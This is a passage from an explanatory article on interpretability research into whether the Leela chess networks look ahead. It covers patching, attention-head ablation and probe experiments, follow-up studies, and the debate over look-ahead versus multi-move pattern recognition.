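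The patching result shows that by layer 10 the activations on h4 contain information that depends on h6 and affects the choice of the knight move, but it does not show what that information is. It could represent the rook's future move, or it could be part of a learned pattern that includes a free path along the h-file. A reader raised the second possibility as an objection about this same puzzle soon after the study appeared.

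### How information gets from h4 to g6

If the network uses the rook's future move to choose the knight move, something has to carry information from h4 to g6. Only attention heads copy information from one square to another, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads separately. Head 12 in layer 12, called L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

Vasil Georgiev, one of the study's authors, had noticed this head and suspected what it does. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In the example, this would be the weight from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move's square to an earlier one's, though the network still computes layer by layer in the usual order.

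To test this, they set only that weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. When they instead kept this weight and set the other 4,095 in the same head to zero, the effect was much smaller.

The timing also fits the patching result. The 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square matters most after layer 12, as one would expect if L12H12 copies information between them.

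In nearly 90% of the puzzles, though, removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. Some of these puzzles may not involve look-ahead, and in others, different heads may carry the same information. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. It shows that the network depends heavily on this one connection in a minority of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments with the value output, measuring the log odds of winning instead of those of the correct move. The results were similar, which makes sense because the policy and value outputs share almost all of the network. L12H12 had an average effect of 0.49 on the log odds of winning. A head in the last layer, L14H3, was important for the value output but not for the policy output.

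### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

A player who considers moving the rook to h4 also has to see what the rook could do from there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this step in attention heads that link squares a particular piece can move between. They inspected attention weights in random positions and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Together these make up more than a fifth of all heads and are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

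The network doesn't have to learn the board's geometry, because each square's input includes, along with the pieces, a fixed code marking which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move. However, these heads also distinguish between types of piece, which the code does not.

The researchers found only weak signs of such heads for other pieces. Queens seem to have a handful at most, perhaps because the network can combine the rook and bishop heads. Pawns move and capture differently, and different heads appear to handle the two. The puzzles contain too few king moves to study heads for kings.

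In the next experiment, they blocked information leaving the 3rd move's target square through the heads for the piece that will land there. In the example, they set to zero every weight that carries information out of h4 in the 29 rook heads, except the one in each head between h4 and d4, where the rook starts. The network could still register that a rook can go from d4 to h4, but these heads could no longer pass on what a rook on h4 would attack, such as the king on h8.

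The example illustrates the method but would be excluded from this test, because it ends on the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles with principal variations longer than three moves, in which the 3rd move still has consequences to work out.

In 60% of the longer puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. This effect was much more common than the one from L12H12, but the intervention was also much larger. For a rook, it removed 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or about 1,800 in total. An intervention this large needs controls. The effect was small when the researchers blocked the heads for other types of piece, or blocked a random square instead of the 3rd move's target square.

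Blocking the heads for other types of piece is the more informative control. Blocking a random square might do little damage because the square is far from the important moves. But the heads for other pieces carry information out of the same important square, so the small effect of blocking them shows that the type of piece matters. If a rook will land on h4, the network depends on where a rook could go from h4, even though no rook is there yet.

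Other explanations remain possible because these heads probably serve many simpler functions, such as finding which pieces attack or defend each other on the current board. A rook head links h4 to d4 and h8 whether or not the network is evaluating a rook move to h4. Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads do not fully explain how Leela looks ahead, and they expect that many heads that do not specialise in one piece also take part.

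### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but they don't show that the network's activations identify the move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modeled on the attention head L12H12. How much information an attention head sends from one square to another depends partly on a comparison of the activations on the two squares. Since L12H12 often gives its largest weight to the 3rd move's target square, a similar comparison should be able to pick out that square.

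The probe works in two steps. It starts from the target square of the 1st move, $t_1$, which is g6 in the example and which the experimenters can read from Leela's own policy output. It then gives every square $y$ on the board a probability of being the target square of the 3rd move, $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl((U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c\bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations on square $y$ at the chosen layer, and $h_{t_1}$ is the list for the 1st move's target square. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce these lists to 32 numbers each, the same size that Leela's attention heads use. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the products to score square $y$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each square's score and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. The constant $c$ is also learned,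 but as printed it is the same for every square, so it cancels out.

For example, suppose the lists have two numbers instead of 32, and $V$ turns the activations on g6 into (2, 1), while $U$ turns those on h4, e5 and b7 into (1.5, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are then 4 for h4, 2 for e5 and 1 for b7. If these were the only squares, the probe would give h4 a probability of 84%, e5 11% and b7 4%.

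In the second step, the probe finds the square the piece starts from, $s_3$, by making the same kind of comparison with the 3rd move's target square:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl((U' h_y)^\top (V' h_{t_3}) + c'\bigr)$$

The second step uses separate matrices, $U'$ and $V'$. It receives the correct target square during training, but in the test it receives the square the first step predicted. In the example, a correct probe would go from g6 to h4 and then from h4 to d4.

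The researchers fitted new matrices instead of using L12H12's own comparison, because training never optimised that head for predicting moves. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose with depth, and after layer 12 the probe identified the 3rd move's target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The 92% refers only to the target square, although the abstract describes it as predicting the move.

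The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters, reached only 15% accuracy. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe gets some useful information even from a random network. Its activations still encode the position of every piece and which squares are one move apart. The difference between 15% and 92% must come from Leela's training.

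Training could produce that difference in more than one way. A trained network has a far better description of the current board than a random one, including which pieces attack which squares. A probe might use this description to predict the 3rd move's likely target square, even if the network never represents the future move. A small network trained to predict that square directly from the board would be a better comparison, but Jenner and colleagues don't report one. The weak network's failures suggest that the task is not trivial, since it gives the 3rd move a probability of no more than 10% even when the first two moves have already been played. But it was trained to play chess in general, not to predict the 3rd move in puzzles.

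Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the probe with the interventions. This case is good because the probe finds the 3rd move with the same kind of comparison as an important attention head, which sends information between the same two squares.

Nothing yet directly connects the two kinds of evidence. Subtracting what the probe had found from the activations often made Leela play worse, but random changes to the activations did similar damage. The experiments also don't show that editing the represented future move makes Leela choose a different first move that fits the new plan.

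Researchers have done something closer to this with Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), released a month after the chess study, describes probes that predict a network's future moves from its activations. One predicts the directions in which boxes will move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers used this probe to edit the activations, the network's actions changed to match. Most of their other probes were also accurate but had little effect when used this way.

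### Where the effects weaken

Besides selecting difficult puzzles, the filter raised the share in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, from 47% in the original Lichess collection to 83%. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The weak network probably misses sacrifices more often than other moves, so puzzles that contain them are more likely to pass.

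When Jenner and colleagues divided the puzzles by this feature, every effect was weaker in the 17% where the two squares differ. The overall pattern stayed the same for most experiments, but not for the ablation of attention head L12H12. In these puzzles, the control, which set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero, did more damage than removing the single weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's.

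One possible explanation is that the important connection in L12H12 leads to the square of the opponent's reply, which in most puzzles is also the square of the 1st move. Jenner and colleagues tested this in the puzzles where the squares differ. Removing the weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's had even less effect, so the explanation appears wrong. They suggest that L12H12 may do a different, less important job in these positions.

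Later results in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) are consistent with this. Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely by which moves share a target square. Among puzzles with three-move solutions, patching L12H12 had its largest effect, 0.73, when the opponent captured on the 1st move's target square and the 3rd move went to a different square, as in the example. When the opponent's reply went to a different square from the 1st move, no attention head had a strong effect.

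L12H12 is therefore good evidence of look-ahead after a sacrifice, but weak evidence of look-ahead in general. The evidence from this head fails for a kind of puzzle that makes up more than half of the original Lichess set. Square patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe support the general claim better, because their results show the same pattern in both groups of puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues later obtained very similar results with the same filters, including a probe accuracy of 90%.

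The puzzles are also unusual positions. Most chess positions have no winning combination, and much of Leela's strength comes from playing those well. Jenner and colleagues report that the mechanisms they found appear much less often in random positions, though they did not measure this systematically. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably can't switch off part of its computation completely, but that it has little influence when simpler rules are enough to find the move. The experiments can't test this guess, since they only detect look-ahead that changes the output or follows a line the experimenters already know.

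Nobody can yet describe the algorithm, which is the biggest gap. Leela might start from a desirable future move, such as checkmate on h4, and look for a 1st move that makes it possible. Or it might start from possible 1st moves and look for good ways to follow up each one. Both would make h4 important and send information from there to g6, so the three lines of evidence are consistent with either. The whole-board term in Leela's attention weights also obscures why L12H12 picks out the right square. Jenner had expected that finding evidence of look-ahead would require understanding how it works, and was surprised at how easily the team found the evidence without that understanding.

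Researchers have since got much further with Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm in a network that plays the game. The network has a separate set of activations, called a path channel, for each direction a box can move. A high value at a location means that a box there will go in that direction. The network builds its plan from both ends, extending these values forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, with negative values at obstacles. A similar account of Leela would have to explain how the network finds the rook's move to h4, and how it uses that move to choose the knight's move to g6.

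## How far ahead does the network look, and along how many lines?

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play as far as the 3rd move. They did not test for internal search, in which the network would compare several lines. In 2025, Cruz used the same T82 network and mostly the same methods to examine later moves in the line and to look for a second line alongside it.

### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

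Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move. Moves that land on the same square share a digit, and each new square gets the next digit. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so the label is 112. Cruz patched every attention head in four kinds of three-move puzzle.

| Label | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player recaptures | L11H10 and L11H13 |
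| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves to another square | L12H12 |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

Averaging over all puzzles hides these differences. Most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles have labels that begin with 11, so L12H12 stands out in the average even though its effect is strong only for 112. It has no obvious function in 111 puzzles, where the 1st and 3rd moves land on the same square, so no information needs to move between them.

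### The 5th and 7th moves

To study longer lines, Cruz used the five-move puzzles in Jenner and colleagues' set and collected about 2,200 more puzzles of exactly seven moves. Patching the 5th move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct 1st move in most kinds of five-move puzzle. The effect was strong for 11223, moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233.

The last three digits seem to explain the order. In 11223, the opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move and the player then moves elsewhere, so the last three moves repeat the 112 pattern. Similarly, 11234 ends like 123, and 11233 ends like 122. In three-move puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square also had the largest effect for 112, then 123, then 122. Cruz concludes that Leela probably processes the 3rd and 5th moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to how neighbouring moves relate rather than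 to how far ahead they are.

That is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, Leela's look-ahead is more general than separate tricks for each distance. But Cruz reports no statistical test of the ordering, which holds only partly for the 7th move. Among seven-move puzzles with the same beginning, those ending in the 122 pattern again show the weakest effect, while the other two patterns show about equal effects.

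Probing also shows that information about future moves gets weaker with distance, though Cruz plots the probes' accuracy without giving exact figures. For puzzles labelled 1123456, accuracy falls with each successive move by the player. For the 7th move it is "considerably low, but still non-negligible", and only slightly better than the accuracy of a probe on a network with random parameters. Patching the 7th move's target square also has a small effect. The 7th move is the player's fourth and comes six moves after the one Leela has to choose, although Cruz's abstract describes this as processing information "up to seven moves ahead". The evidence for the 7th move is slight, while the 5th has much better support, at least in puzzles like 11223.

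The tests may understate how far ahead Leela looks. Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves of the seven-move solutions, but set no such condition for the 5th and 7th moves. If Leela would have continued differently, the published solution was the wrong target for training the probe.

### L12H12 for mates, L12H17 for other positions

L12H12 also carries information over longer distances. In 11223 puzzles, Cruz's ablations suggest that it connects the 5th move's target square directly to the 1st move's, and also to the 3rd move's. When the 3rd and 5th moves both fit the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the 5th usually takes precedence. In a few kinds of seven-move puzzle, the ablations show a small effect on the connection from the 7th move's target square to the 1st move's.

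Another head in the same layer, L12H17, has little effect in three-move puzzles but a large one in some five-move puzzles, where it still carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. Cruz finds that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate and L12H17 matters more when it does not. This helps explain why removing the single most important weight in L12H12 had so little effect in most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, since another head can carry the same information in positions without a mate.

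Cruz's rules for when each head is active have exceptions. L12H17 is supposed to respond when the first two moves share a target square and the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, especially if the 5th returns to the square of the 1st. Yet patching it also has a strong effect in 11222 puzzles, where the 4th and 5th moves share a square, and in 12223 puzzles, where the first two moves do not. L12H12 also doesn't follow its rule in 12334 puzzles, as Cruz acknowledges. Cruz derived the rules from these results, and nobody has tested them on new puzzles.

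### Where are the opponent's moves?

Cruz found no kind of puzzle in which patching the target square of an opponent's reply (the 2nd or 4th move) had a significant effect of its own, when that square differed from the target squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the 2nd move. One would expect Leela to represent these replies, because a player who calculates a line has to work them out.

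By contrast, the probes predict the opponent's target squares in 12345 puzzles with high accuracy, which mostly peaks at layer 13. The 4th move is harder to predict than the 5th. This is odd if Leela works through the line in order, because the player's 5th move normally answers the opponent's 4th. Leela might represent the end of the line more clearly than the replies along the way, or the 4th moves in these puzzles may vary more.

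As with the 3rd move, Cruz's comparison with a random network leaves open the possibility that the probes may be computing the replies from a good description of the current board. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, used a stricter control. They fine-tuned an image-generating model to draw the best move onto a picture of a chessboard, then trained probes to find the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's next move. They also gave the same kind of probe a plain description of the board and the correct 1st move. On a measure of how highly the probe ranks the right squares, probes scored 47.8% for the reply using the model's activations and 40.9% using the description. For the player's next move, they scored 47.1% and 41.4%. Chance was below 3%. The model therefore held some information about both future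 moves, but the description alone accounted for most of what the probes could read. These figures do not transfer to Leela, whose probes have not yet been tested against a control this strict.

### More layers do not mean more moves

Each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, so a longer calculation might need more layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a related question in Maia-3. Like Leela, Maia-3 treats each square as a token, but instead of trying to play the best move, it takes an Elo rating as input and predicts the move a human of that strength would play. The version Litman studied has 23 million parameters and eight layers.

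Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, leaving the network's parameters alone, and removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn. The average layer on which a move depends is then

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change in the move's score when the heads of layer $\ell$ are missing, one at a time. For moves that fork the enemy king and queen, this average rose at every step. Over the whole range it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces.

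Litman notes the resemblance to human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But the average also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders, and it rose for quiet moves, which neither attack nor capture anything. For the mate puzzles, which are a better test, Litman measured how much more the solution shifted than the network's best alternative in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should have been largest for mates in three. Maia-3 depends on later layers when it imitates stronger players, but there is no sign that it calculates more moves there.

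### Two lines in one position

To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz needed positions in which it has two likely first moves. Cruz used puzzles with three-move solutions that do not end in mate. Leela had to assign at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After either one, it had to assign at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

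Cruz altered each board so that the 1st moves of both the solution line (A) and the alternative line (B) became worse, then patched one square at a time. Unsurprisingly, patching the target square of B's 1st move consistently raised the odds of A's 1st move. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's 3rd move often did so too, and the same happened with the lines reversed. The effects were clearest in the kinds of puzzle where L12H12 is important.

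This is the best evidence that Leela represents future moves from two lines at once. In a search, bad news about one continuation should make the program turn to another, and Leela's output changes in just that way. But the output would also change like this if the two lines never met inside the network. Its probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that hurts one move helps the rest. Suppose Leela gives 45% to each of the two moves and 10% to all others. A patch lowers the score of line B's 1st move by 0.69, which halves its weight, and leaves every other score alone. The probability of line A's move then becomes

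$$\frac{0.45}{0.45+0.225+0.10}\approx 0.58$$

and its log odds rise by about 0.5, although nothing in the network's computation for line A has changed.

The test shows that in both line A and line B, the square of the 3rd move supports the same line's 1st move. It does not show that Leela evaluates the final position of each line or uses these evaluations to choose. Two separately learned patterns, each favouring one line's 1st move, could produce the same result. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

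Lichess puzzles have only one winning first move, so one of the two moves is a mistake even though they are equal in Leela's policy output. If Leela does compare lines, the comparison has largely failed in these positions, and they may not be typical of how it chooses when it is confident. The sample is also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz plots separately.

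L12H12 mostly carried information within each of the two lines, from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In a few positions that Cruz set up by hand, where both lines lead to mate, it also connected the 3rd move of one line with the 1st move of the other. Cruz suggests that this could be a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler possibility is that L12H12 connects promising squares regardless of which line they belong to. It also tends to follow the mating line in puzzles where Leela plays a different move, which fits the finding by Sandmann and colleagues that later processing can override look-ahead.

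Jenner described a more direct test in his AXRP interview with Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to begin a mating sequence, the team interfered with one of the moves, and Leela's value output still showed a win. When they interfered with both, it no longer did. The value output estimates the result of the game, so this test avoids a problem with move probabilities, where one move gains whatever another loses. The result is consistent with Leela taking the best of several options, as a search does at the player's own turn. But it could also come from two separate signs of mate, either of which is enough to push the evaluation close to its maximum. The team tried this only briefly, never found a way to collect such puzzles automatically, and did not publish the experiment.

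### Splitting a newer network into readable parts

Patching and probing start from a line the experimenter already knows. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to break the whole computation into small parts and see which ones lead to a move. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, it solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles, 89% of mates in three, 78% of mates in four and 71% of mates in five.

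In each layer of BT4, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes each square separately. In both stages, a single activation usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so it has no simple meaning. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for each stage that gives nearly the same output but uses only a few parts at a time.

The stand-in for the MLP is a transcoder:

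$$z=\text{Top-}K(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_D\,z+b_D$$

It takes the activations $x$ on one square and computes 16,384 numbers, called features. It keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining feature adds its own fixed pattern to the output $\hat y$. Training brings $\hat y$ as close as possible to the MLP's real output. Because so few features are active at once, each one is more likely to represent something specific, such as a pawn that can capture a piece.

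For attention they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which has 16,384 very simple heads per layer, with 30 active on each square. An ordinary attention head copies a list of numbers from one square to another. A Lorsa head copies just one:

$$z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{64}A_{ij}\,(w_V^\top x_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the head's activation on square $i$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to square $j$, and $w_V^\top x_j$ is the number it computes from that square. Each term of the sum shows how much one square contributed, so a researcher can see, for example, that an activation on h7 comes from a bishop on d3.

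To check what a feature stands for, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule in chess terms and ran it on many positions. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
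| The target square of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules work well for simple facts and less well for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to features being narrower than the rules, so that several features share what a chess player would call one idea. They published such checks for about 20 of nearly half a million features. Three chess players also rated how consistently features responded on a scale from 1 to 5, giving transcoder features an average of 4.15 and the MLP's original units 2.05. Monroe and colleagues trained a related tool on Maia-3 and found many features for forks, pins and other tactics.

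### From features to a move

To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature's contribution from BT4 and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the 200 features with the most influence. Then they remove these one by one and draw an arrow from each to any feature in a later layer that changes by more than 10%. They call the resulting graph the move's reasoning pathway.

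One of their graphs covers the knight sacrifice on g6, Jenner and colleagues' main example. It contains features that mark the h7 pawn's control of g6, a group of features for a rook attack at h4, and others that pass information from h4 to g6. The method found the future rook move in a different network, without anyone specifying where to look. It also found the pawn's control of g6, which makes Black's capture possible, although patching had shown no separate effect for the opponent's replies. However, this is a single puzzle, and people chose the features' names.

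In Lin and colleagues' most detailed example, White can mate in one by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, which is also check, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, while Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending that square. Three Lorsa features carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the mate's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting their contributions twice lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal, and the reversed signal may never occur in a real position. A different feature marks squares that the enemy rook defends, and is active on g7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability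 of the mate fell to 9.3%. The network's output therefore depends both on the bishop protecting h7 and on the rook not defending it.

BT4 still preferred another move, apparently because of White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the mate's probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that marks this pawn raised it to 90.6%. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without the pawn's feature, another feature that marks a possible queen exchange fell by 37%. Lin and colleagues infer that BT4 treats the queen as safe where it is, which biases it against moving the queen and towards the more cautious pawn capture.

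This explanation accounts for little of the g2 result. When they pushed down the queen-exchange feature at double strength, the mate gained 3.6 percentage points, compared with more than 60 from removing the pawn feature. The queen capture on d7 gained 2.0 points, whereas removing the pawn feature had cut it from 26.1% to 0.3%. So a different mechanism must be responsible for most of the change. They also tested a feature for rook threats near the king, which changed the pawn capture by only 3 points. They found a feature that causes the error but did not work out how it does so.

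### Are BT4's candidate moves separate?

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features of each pathway and calculated path overlap, the number of features the two share divided by the number that occur in either. Path overlap averages 7.1%, or about 13 shared features. When the two moves start from the same square, it rises to 13.7%, or about 24. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%.

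The other two measures use the arrows between features. Path cohesion is the average proportional change in a later feature when the experimenters remove an earlier one from the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average for two features from different pathways. In positions where BT4's favourite move leads its second choice by at least 80 percentage points, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

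Some of this separation follows from how the network is built. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of its source and target squares, and Lin and colleagues show that by the last layer nearly all the influence comes from those two squares. Two moves with different squares must therefore depend on different activations by the end. In positions where one move leads by 80 percentage points, the next has at most 10%, and Lin and colleagues say they mainly analyse moves above 25% because the rest are more prone to noise. Noise alone would also reduce the overlap between the two moves' lists of influential features.

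The measures also compare candidate first moves rather than lines. The two pathways would look just as separate if all the features behind a move described the current board, as most of those in the missed mate do. To find internal search this way, researchers would have to identify the features that represent later positions in each line and show that changing the network's evaluation of one of those positions changes its choice between the first moves.

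## Is this look-ahead or recognition of multi-move patterns?

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, Leela's choice of the knight sacrifice on g6 depends on the square h4, which the rook reaches only on the third move. Soon after the study appeared, p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, objected that a large store of learned patterns would produce the same dependence. p.b. later tested Leela on composed chess problems to support this view.

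### Patterns that include future squares

p.b. set out the objection in the comments on a post about the study by Jenner and colleagues. During training, moving the knight to g6 often turns out well when the black king is on h8, White covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. The network therefore learns to favour the move in such positions. Sometimes the sacrifice fails, because a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or because a black knight on g2 guards h4. From these failures the network learns exceptions. It ends up with a detailed pattern that covers three moves and includes conditions on squares where pieces have yet to land.

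A network with many such patterns would give the same results in the experiments. The pattern depends on whether a rook can safely use h4, so overwriting the activations on h4 would make the knight move less likely. Some attention head would have to carry the information to g6, because the score of the knight move depends on the activations there. A probe could also read the rook's destination, because each pattern comes with its own third move. p.b. concludes that these methods cannot distinguish the two explanations, even in principle. Any network that solves the puzzles must process this information, and the dispute is about how.

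According to p.b., the difference would appear in unusual positions. Suppose no training game had contained a bishop blocking this kind of mate. A network that looks ahead would work out the position after the rook's move, combine it with what it has learned about bishops in general, and reject the sacrifice. A network that relies on patterns would still play it, because even if it had a general circuit for finding which squares a bishop can reach, training would not have connected that circuit to the knight move.

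p.b. also compares this with human play. A good player would make the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game and only check that the familiar conditions hold. Calculating is slower and takes effort, but it works in positions unlike any the player has seen. Almost every deep combination is new in its details, so p.b. argues that no store of patterns could cover them all.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead are the ends of a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image, with the king on a8. A more general version would represent that the h7 pawn cannot safely capture anything on g6, which would also help with captures there by other pieces. Similarly, a network that has learned that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4 might extend this to a rook on h3, to all rook mates, or to mates by other pieces.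 Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the attention heads his team found take part in a wide range of positions.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that Leela stores each pattern separately. It does not refute p.b., who accepts that patterns can share general circuits. A head that links squares a rook's move apart would be useful whether the network looks ahead or recognizes multi-move patterns. The sharing is also limited, since L12H12 works mainly after sacrifices and matters most when the line ends in mate.

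### Removing something from the training data

p.b. proposed a thought experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. They would choose one tactical motif and remove it from the mate-prediction examples only. The network would still learn to play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it has never learned that this one leads to mate, and p.b. expects it to fail.

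Jenner predicted that the network would pass if the motif was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also noted that the result depends on how many layers the two outputs share. If they share nearly all of them, as in Leela, the mate prediction could use representations built for choosing moves, so a pass would not show that the network had followed the line to its end. Removing the motif from all the training data would be a stricter test.

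Mészáros and colleagues ran a similar test on their chess transformer, but removed a type of position instead of a tactical motif. The training set had about 528 million positions, from which they removed the 2.5 million that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on 1,000 puzzles with such positions and 1,000 ordinary ones. It found every move of the solution in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 16. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier.

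The network played worse in stranger positions. When Mészáros and colleagues filled boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 3.7% were among Stockfish's top three, which may be no better than chance with so many legal moves available. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, so an unfamiliar one barely weakens its play.

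These results fit Jenner's spectrum better than they fit pure look-ahead or pure pattern recognition. The network applies what it has learned to positions with an extra queen, but forks and pins work in much the same way there, so flexible patterns could explain this success as well as look-ahead could.

### The test on composed problems

p.b. tested Leela directly by comparing its two outputs. If Leela plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value output should show an almost certain win. If it chooses the move because of a pattern, the value output might show only moderate winning chances.

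The positions came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent positions that would rarely arise in a game and try to make the solution hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems, removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems in which a single move wins. In 1,274 of these, White mates in fewer than ten moves.

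Leela's policy output ranked the winning move first in slightly more than half of the problems. Chess positions have about 30 legal moves on average, so random guessing would succeed far less often. But several results look unlike calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones.
- In the mates it solved, its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40%, whatever the depth. In those it failed to solve, the average was about 30%.
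- When White had much less material than Black, the average winning chances fell to about zero, even in problems that Leela solved.

The result for depth is weak evidence because the problems differ in more than depth. As p.b. explains, the composer of a short mate has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move is often the surprising one, while longer mates can begin more naturally. A network that looks ahead a little might therefore also find the long ones easier to start.

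The winning chances are more informative. Jenner and colleagues had found that the value output depends on many of the same components as the policy output, so a mate that the network has found should affect both. Suppose that Leela gives a 100% chance of winning whenever it has found the mate, and otherwise 30%, as in the unsolved problems. An average of 40% would then mean that it had found the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved:

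$$\frac{40-30}{100-30}\approx 0.14$$

This is only a rough guide. p.b. suspects that the gap between 40% and 30% comes from differences between the problems, such as material, and if so, the true share would be smaller. The true share would be larger if the network sometimes finds a mate without fully using it in its evaluation. The clearest cases are the problems in which White is far behind in material, where Leela chose the winning move even though its value output rated the position as almost hopeless.

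p.b. concluded that a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles cannot come from deliberate calculation. But p.b. also accepted that the results would fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps.

### Jenner's replies and what both sides accept

Jenner thought that many of the problems were too hard for Leela. The first move may look natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins, so Leela can get it right partly by luck. One would then expect a low estimate of the winning chances, which would show that Leela failed to solve those problems, but not that it never looks ahead.

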